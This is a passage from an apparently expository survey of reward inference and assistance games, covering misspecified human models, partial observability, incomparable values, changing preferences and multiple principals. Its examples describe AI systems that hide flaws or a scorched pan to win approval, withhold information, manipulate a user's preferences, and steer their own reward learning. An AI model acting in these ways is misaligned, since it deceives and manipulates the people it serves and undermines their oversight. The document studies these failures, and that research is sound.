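*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct ranking of strategies, although Skalse and Abate had presumed in 2022 that it would. In the paper, the distance between two reward functions is 0 if they rank all strategies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. However close the assumed and true discount factors are, this distance can reach about 0.5. It can also reach about 0.5 if the robot is slightly wrong about what the human thinks her actions lead to. According to *Partial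 Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), both results probably apply to most models of behaviour. Economists' estimates of how much people discount the future vary widely, so errors in the discount factor far larger than 0.01 are likely.

Small errors in the observed behaviour can be just as misleading. With $\beta = 1$, a cook who prefers rich food by 0.01 picks it 50.25% of the time, and one who prefers light food by 0.01 picks rich food 49.75% of the time, so an error of half a percentage point can reverse the preference the robot infers. This mistake loses the cook only 0.01, which hardly matters unless her choices are far noisier than the robot thinks. If her true $\beta$ were 0.001, the same percentages would mean a preference of 10, and the mistake would lose her 10.

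Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although they begin with a negative result. For any data set from a task with continuous actions, they can construct a human who behaves almost exactly as the robot assumes but still leads it to infer a very wrong reward. This human is contrived, because her behaviour departs from the model only at the exact actions in the data.

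Their positive result excludes such cases by assuming that the log-probability of each action is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes her switch to vanilla. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}(\pi^* \,\Vert\, \tilde\pi)\big].$$

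The left side is the average squared error in the inferred parameters. $D_{KL}$ measures how far the human's actual choice probabilities $\pi^*$ are from the assumed ones $\tilde\pi$, averaged over the situations she gets into. The constant $c$ is the strength of the concavity. Halving $D_{KL}$ halves the bound.

The bound can be too loose to help. For a wrong discount factor, Hong and colleagues show that $D_{KL}$ is at most

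$$\frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\,|\tilde\gamma - \gamma^*|,$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $R_{\max}$ the largest reward. With five actions, rewards up to 1, and factors of 0.90 and 0.91, this comes to about 11. Even a person who always takes the same action differs by only 1.6 from a model that picks among the five at random.

The experiments are therefore more persuasive than the bound. Hong and colleagues simulated people who overestimated their control, undervalued later rewards or were still learning the task, and small errors in the human model produced small errors in the inferred reward. The researchers also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players did not compensate enough for gravity and often crashed before moving far enough sideways. The robot's estimate of where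 the players were trying to land steadily improved as the researchers changed its human model from a near-perfect pilot towards an imitation of these players.

But in that game the robot had only one number to learn, the position of the pad, so it could not infer large rewards that cancel each other. Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true in practice. The robot's model of the human also moved straight towards the correct one, while a designer who corrects one bias may leave another in place. The two sets of results are compatible. Small errors in the human model can have small effects on the inferred reward when the robot already knows the reward's form and has only a few numbers to learn, but nothing guarantees this when it considers every possible reward function.

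### A flaw in judgement read as a preference

Some errors in the robot's model of the human are large, and more data makes their effects worse. Suppose a robot builds houses, and the principal can approve each one or have it torn down. If the robot builds openly, 80% of the houses are flawless. She keeps those, which are worth 10 each, and has the rest torn down, so the average value is 8. The robot can also build in a way that hides any flaws. If she objects to this method, as nearly everyone would, approving such a house is worth −100 to her. If she likes it, the house is worth 11. The robot assigns a 1% probability to her liking it.

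Its human model says that she acts well on her own preferences, so it expects her to refuse a house with hidden flaws 95% of the time if she objects and never if she doesn't. In fact she approves every such house, because she can't see the flaws. Suppose the first few houses hide their flaws by accident:

| Houses approved | Probability that she likes hidden flaws | Expected value of hiding them |
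|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | −4.8 |
| 1 | 17% | −2.3 |
| 2 | 80% | 7.8 |
| 3 | 99% | 10.8 |

After the third approval, the robot estimates that hiding flaws is worth more than the 8 from building openly, so it starts hiding them on purpose. She loses 100 with each further approval, while the robot becomes more certain that it is serving her well. She can veto without penalty throughout, but this doesn't protect her because she can't tell when to do it.

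A robot can make the same mistake when someone gives up on a puzzle she can't solve without a hint. If the robot assumes she could have solved it alone, it will conclude that she didn't want to, and it won't give her the hint.

In the house example, the error comes from the likelihoods rather than the prior, since the robot began with 99% confidence in the right belief. If the robot's model of the human included the fact that she can't see hidden flaws, an approval would be equally likely under both preferences, and the probability of the wrong preference would stay at 1%.

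### People who see only part of what the robot did

Few principals see everything their assistants do, so a robot trained on their ratings learns what looks good to them. Suppose a kitchen robot sometimes scorches a pan, and the cook rates each evening by what she can see:

| What the robot does | True value to her | Her rating |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the scorched pan in view | −2 | −2 |
| Hides the scorched pan | −2 | 1 |
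| Cleans the kitchen quietly | 4 | 2 |
| Cleans it and interrupts her to show her | 3 | 3 |

The robot gets higher ratings for hiding the pan, which doesn't benefit her, and for interrupting her, which makes her evening worse. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, call the first deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. They prove that, under specific conditions, RLHF must produce at least one of the two when raters see only part of what happened.

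Modelling what the human can see helps the robot infer her utility, but it isn't always enough. Lang and colleagues show that if the robot knows exactly what she sees and what she believes about the rest, her feedback sometimes determines her utility up to a constant. In other cases, several utilities remain possible however much feedback she gives. For instance, if she never learns about scorched pans, the robot can't learn from her ratings how much she minds them.

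In an assistance game, the assistant has no incentive to look good, but it may still have reasons to hide things. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons and colleagues (2024) study games where each player may see things the other can't. They prove that if the human decides only by immediate outcomes, the assistant may need to interfere with what she sees to learn her preferences. For example, a shopper who always takes the cheaper wine reveals nothing about her taste until the assistant covers the prices. The assistant doesn't need to interfere for this reason if the human plays optimally or can tell it what she likes.

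They also show that a Boltzmann human can give the assistant a reason to hide information. As a new illustration, suppose a new dish is better than the usual one by either 2 or 10, with equal probability, and $\beta = 1$. If the assistant tells the cook the exact improvement, she picks the new dish 88% of the time when it is 2 and almost always when it is 10, for an average gain of 5.88. If it tells her only that the average improvement is 6, she picks the new dish 99.8% of the time, and the average gain rises to 5.99.

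A cook who never made mistakes would gain 6 either way, so the only reason to hide the details is the Boltzmann formula, in which people make more mistakes when less is at stake. If real cooks don't become more reliable when they hear only the average, the assistant has withheld information without helping them.

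## Principals whose preferences conflict or change

A cook may not have one settled utility for a robot to learn. This problem is separate from the robot being wrong about how she makes choices. She may care about things she can't rank against each other, not yet know what she likes, or come to like whatever the robot recommends. The robot may also be making recommendations for several people at once.

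### Forced choices between incomparable options

In one example, Benavoli and colleagues give the principal two utilities instead of one. Suppose the options are amounts of butter, and the utilities are the cook's own enjoyment and that of her guests:

| Units of butter | Her enjoyment | Her guests' enjoyment |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 7.25 | 1.79 |
| 5.2 | 9.10 | 8.88 |
| 6.8 | 9.47 | 3.05 |

She picks 6.8 units over 2.8 because it is better for both her and her guests. She can't rank 5.2 against 6.8, because 6.8 is slightly better for her and 5.2 is much better for her guests. Tasting both again wouldn't help her decide, though it might if she couldn't tell them apart.

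Benavoli and colleagues suppose that if she has to choose anyway, she gives her own enjoyment a weight $w$ and her guests' a weight $1-w$, and that $w$ varies around an average $t$ from one occasion to the next. She picks 6.8 units whenever $w$ is above 0.94. If $t$ is close to 0.94, she will pick 6.8 about half the time and 5.2 the rest.

To a robot that assumes a single utility, these reversals look like noise. Let $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ be the amounts by which $x$ is better than $y$ on each utility, and let $\tau$ be roughly the standard deviation of the weight. If the weight doesn't vary much, then

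$$P(x \text{ over } y) \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{t\Delta_1 + (1-t)\Delta_2}{\tau\,|\Delta_1 - \Delta_2|}\right).$$

This is the Gaussian noise model with a noise level that depends on the pair. Suppose $t = 0.5$ and $\tau = 0.1$, and a new dish is 4.1 better than the usual one for her and 3.9 worse for her guests. Its average gain is 0.1, and she picks it 55% of the time. A pinch of salt that improves a dish by 0.1 for both her and her guests has the same average gain, but she picks the salted version every time, so no single value of $\sigma$ fits both results.

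The robot may then override her even though she hasn't made any mistakes, because a robot that is certain of the utility never defers to someone who seems to make them. Benavoli and colleagues consider this a basic flaw in how developers align language models, because annotators usually have to pick one of two answers.

### Letting her answer "neither"

Their remedy is to let her say that neither option is better. Suppose the robot's model has two utilities, and the robot initially considers each dish equally likely to be better on each one. The chance that the two utilities conflict is then 50%. If she has to choose and picks $x$, that chance stays at 50%, because her answer rules out only that $y$ is better on both and makes it more likely that $x$ is better on both. If she answers "neither", the chance of conflict rises to 100%. In a simulation by Benavoli and colleagues, 100 choices among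 60 options let the robot recover both utilities, up to changes that preserve each ranking.

The decision to defer also changes, because the robot now has two payoffs and can rank two actions only if one is better on both. Benavoli and colleagues assume that the cook keeps her usual dish unless the new one is better on both, so deferring to her about the new dish is worth (0, 0), while acting is worth (4.1, −3.9). Neither option is better on both payoffs, so the robot no longer has a reason to override her, but it has no reason to ask her either.

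They state that deferring to an errorless principal is never dominated: no alternative is better for both of her utilities. This is weaker than the original result, in which deferring was always optimal. The claim can also fail if the robot averages over its uncertainty before comparing the payoffs. Suppose a dish is equally likely to be 10 better for the principal and 1 worse for her guests, or the reverse. She would refuse it in both cases, so deferring is worth 0 to her and 0 to her guests, while acting is worth 4.5 to each on average. This counterexample is new and assumes that she refuses whenever her utilities conflict.

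### Whether there is a true weighting to learn

With enough forced choices, a robot could estimate the average weight $t$ very precisely. Spizzirri (2026) objects in *The Specification Trap* that the robot can't learn what is best from such a number. The objection comes from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who argued that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. A utility function ranks every pair of outcomes, so if Berlin was right, no utility function can represent everything a person values. On this view, $t$ describes how the cook tends to break deadlocks, and more questions would not reveal the correct weighting because "there is no right weighting to know".

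The strongest reply is that the robot can keep several utilities without weighting them, discard any option that is worse than another on all of them, and leave the rest unranked. Benavoli and colleagues add that the robot can learn such incomplete preferences by ordinary Bayesian updating. Its uncertainty about the cook is separate from the gaps in her ranking, so it could be certain that she has no ranking of two dishes.

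Spizzirri answers that this only postpones the problem. When the robot acts, it has to weight the values after all, pick arbitrarily, or ask a person every time, which doesn't scale. This is a serious difficulty for Spizzirri's example, an automated content moderator that has to balance free expression against safety. The objection is weaker for a recommender, which can show the cook both dishes and let her decide. She can choose dinner without already having a ranking, and the app needs to ask her only when no option is best on every count.

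### A principal who is still learning her tastes

A cook who has never tried saffron may have a definite utility for it without knowing what that utility is. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models this situation as a game of repeated choices. In each round the human requests an option, the robot provides either that option or another, and the human finds out how good the provided option was. The robot observes what she requests but not how much she enjoys what she gets.

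If the principal already knows her tastes and only occasionally asks for the wrong thing, the robot can give her whatever she has requested most often. With two dishes, if she requests the better one 80% of the time, the total expected loss is at most five times the difference in value between the dishes, no matter how many rounds they play.

The same rule can fail permanently if she is still learning. Suppose her usual dish is always worth 0.5, and a new one is worth 1 on four evenings out of five and 0 on the other. She tries the new one on a bad evening, concludes that it is worth 0, and goes back to her usual dish. The robot follows her requests, so she never tastes the new dish again and loses 0.3 per evening on average. Chan and colleagues prove that a robot can avoid this by continuing to offer every option, though less and less often. This works as long as she most often requests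 whatever has had the best average so far.

A person who learns badly alone can be easy for a robot to help. Suppose she repeats a dish after a good dinner and switches to a random one after a bad dinner. On her own, she would keep abandoning her best dish. But the robot can infer from each request whether the last dinner was good, so together they can do as well as the best possible learner. In simulations with four options and 50 rounds, a human who followed this rule with help from a trained robot lost 3.5 points compared with always having the best option, while the best unassisted learner lost 3.2.

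Chan and colleagues also measured how much a robot's help changed the total reward, where each round paid 0 or 1:

| How the simulated human learns | Robot has the right model | Robot assumes she knows her tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Best so far, with 10% random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats after a win, switches after a loss | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks options by their chance of being best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
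| Favours promising options she has rarely tried | +2.43 | +1.28 |

The wrong assumption made the robot worse than no help for three of these four learners. A robot trained on the human in the first row helped all four, so it may be a reasonable choice when the designer doesn't know how people learn. However, no real people took part, and none of the trained robots improved on a human who already learned almost optimally.

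### Recommendations that change tastes

In the bandit game, the human's tastes stay the same while she discovers them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) lets $\theta$ itself change, partly in response to the robot's actions. In its main example, a recommender can turn a user, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist. Bob initially values each such recommendation at −100, but would value it at +100 after the change.

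If doing nothing is worth 0, three recommendations in a row have these totals:

| Whose tastes count | Total for influencing Bob | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Bob at each moment | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 | influence him |
| Bob at the end | +300 | influence him |
| Bob at the start | −300 | do nothing |

More data about Bob wouldn't show which row is right, because the robot already knows what he would want in each state. Carroll and colleagues argue that existing systems choose a row implicitly. A recommender trained to maximise clicks over time is closest to the first row, and standard RLHF, where people rate an answer after reading it, is closest to the second.

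The option in the third row can lock people into the preferences they have when the robot learns them, even though it seems safest. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist by then, the robot will try to keep him one. This option can also make people miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A robot serving his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

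A recommender that plans only a short way ahead has less reason to try to change someone's preferences. Suppose a cook values her usual dinners at 2 points a day, and would value vegetable dishes at −1 for the first 30 days and 3 after that. Switching loses 90 points in the first month and gains 1 a day afterwards, so an app that adds up her enjoyment as she feels it at the time should switch her only if it plans more than 120 days ahead. But a short horizon can also encourage harmful influence. Clickbait gets attention today and loses the user's trust later, and only a system that looks further ahead will account for that loss.

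Many people would approve of the vegetables. If the new dishes were very salty instead, the influence would look much worse, even though the numbers could be the same. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematics of such a problem may not determine the right objective. They compared eight objectives and found that each either encouraged undesirable influence in some cases or was too cautious. One of their own proposals allows a strategy only if every version of the person would find it at least as good as the robot doing nothing. In Bob's case, that leaves doing nothing as the robot's only option.

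### Whether a robot can steer the answers it learns from

A robot that can change what people want might also change what they say they want. In *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, Stuart Armstrong (2016) argued that a robot in an assistance game has a reason to do this, because if it can predict and manipulate the human, it can make her confirm that she has whatever reward function is easiest to maximise.

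Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, replied that this can't happen in the usual Bayesian model. There, $\theta$ exists before the robot's first action, and the human's answers are only evidence about it. Whatever the robot plans to do, its expected posterior is then equal to its prior:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(\theta \mid \text{signals})\big] = P(\theta)$$

The robot learns nothing about $\theta$ from an answer it knows it forced, and it has no reason to try to influence an answer unless it knows that it can.

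In an example from a commenter called jessicata, a robot assigns a 40% chance that someone likes heroin, in which case it is worth 5 to her, and a 60% chance that she dislikes it, in which case it is worth −5. The robot expects her to report her taste correctly 80% of the time, whether or not she has taken the drug. Giving her heroin is worth −1 on average and wouldn't make her answer more informative, so the robot doesn't give it to her.

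The result reverses if the robot uses one model to predict her answers and another to interpret them. Suppose it correctly predicts that she will say she likes heroin after taking it, but still treats that answer as 80% reliable. It then expects to end up 73% confident that she likes the drug, so it estimates that giving it to her is worth +2.3. Christiano considered such a design odd, and jessicata pointed out that the assistance-game literature doesn't use it.

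Armstrong answered that the two models needn't contradict each other. If a robot assumes people are always rational and predicts that she will want more heroin after being forced to take it, it can conclude that she values heroin in that situation. In a later post, *Biased reward-learning in CIRL*, he wrote this as a compound reward, under which she wants one thing if the robot manipulates her and another if it doesn't. Formally, $\theta$ is fixed and the robot only learns it, but in practice the robot still chooses which goal she will pursue and can pick the easier one.

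*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) makes the dispute precise with an example. An agent has to find out whether it should become a banker, which would earn it 10 points, or a doctor, which would earn it 1. It learns the answer by asking a parent. If both parents know the same fact about which career is right, the agent can't influence the result by choosing whom to ask. But if the answer it gets determines which career is right, and the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the agent will ask the mother, even if doing so reduces its reward by 1 point under either career.

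Such an agent may also avoid learning. In a simulation, both parents would have said "doctor" if asked, and each move reduced the reward by 0.1. As long as the agent asked neither parent, its rules gave each career a weight of one half, so going straight to the banker's money seemed to yield a reward of 4.9. The agent earned −0.1 under the doctor's reward function.

Whether the robot can expect to gain by steering its own beliefs depends on whether its actions can affect $\theta$. If they can't, and the robot uses one consistent model to predict and interpret signals, Christiano is right that it can't expect to gain. If the designer instead defines the reward as whatever the human ends up saying, Armstrong is right that it can. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be open to steering.

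As a fix, they propose defining the reward as what the human would have said if nobody had switched the robot on. The robot can still change what she says, but this no longer changes its goal. However, the robot has to work out what would have happened without it. The fix also answers Carroll's question of whose tastes count by choosing those she would have had without the robot, so the robot gets no reward for helping her develop better ones.

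### Several principals

When there is more than one principal, each can have a reason to misreport their preferences, even if everyone's tastes are fixed and known to them. Suppose an app gives each of three housemates the average of the butter amounts they request. They want 4, 4 and 7 units, so honest requests produce 5. If the other two are honest, the third housemate can get 7 by asking for 13.

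In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) study a robot that tries to maximise the sum of several people's utilities while each person cares only about her own. They show that if the robot learns from demonstrations using maximum-entropy IRL, the method from the grid-world experiment on teaching, a person can quickly compute which exaggerated demonstration benefits her most.

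If the app instead served the middle request, which is 4, nobody could gain by lying, as long as each person had one ideal amount and liked others less the further they were from it. The cook whose utility dipped between 3.5 and 6.5 units doesn't meet that condition. For unrestricted preferences, Allan Gibbard proved in 1978 that if a method always gives everyone a best strategy, whatever the others do, it must be one of two kinds or a random mixture of them. One kind limits the outcome to two possibilities and the other lets one person choose from a fixed set, so neither is much use to three people choosing from a whole cookbook.

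Fickinger and colleagues propose learning from actions that matter to people in their own right. A person then chooses her demonstration $\tau_i$ to maximise

$$\beta R_i(\tau_i) + \mathbb{E}\,R_i(\text{robot's action}),$$

where $\beta$ is the importance of her own action relative to the robot's, not her rationality. Suppose each housemate cooks one dinner for herself before the app takes over, and she rates dinners in whole points from 0 to 10. Cooking something other than her favourite loses her at least 1 point, and influencing the app gains her at most 10. If her own dinner matters more than ten times as much as the app's, she should cook what she likes.

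Smaller values of $\beta$ also help. In a vote with three people and three options, a person has a reason to vote strategically under one third of possible utilities if she cares only about the result, and under one ninth if she cares equally about her own vote. But in Fickinger and colleagues' grid-world simulation, the strategic person became honest only when $\beta$ was above 100. The more a robot can do for people compared with what they do for themselves, the less this method protects it from exaggeration.

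Even honest demonstrations may not be enough, because they show only what each person likes best. If two people value three dishes at (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4, 0.6), the middle dish has the highest total, 0.8, but neither would cook it for herself. Fickinger and colleagues therefore suggest that the robot let each person benefit from an action only once, so that she also reveals her second and third choices. They prove a limit on how far the resulting total can fall short of the best one, but this limit loosens as the number of options grows. Adding up utilities also requires a common scale, and people's choices don't show whether one person's point is worth as much as another's.
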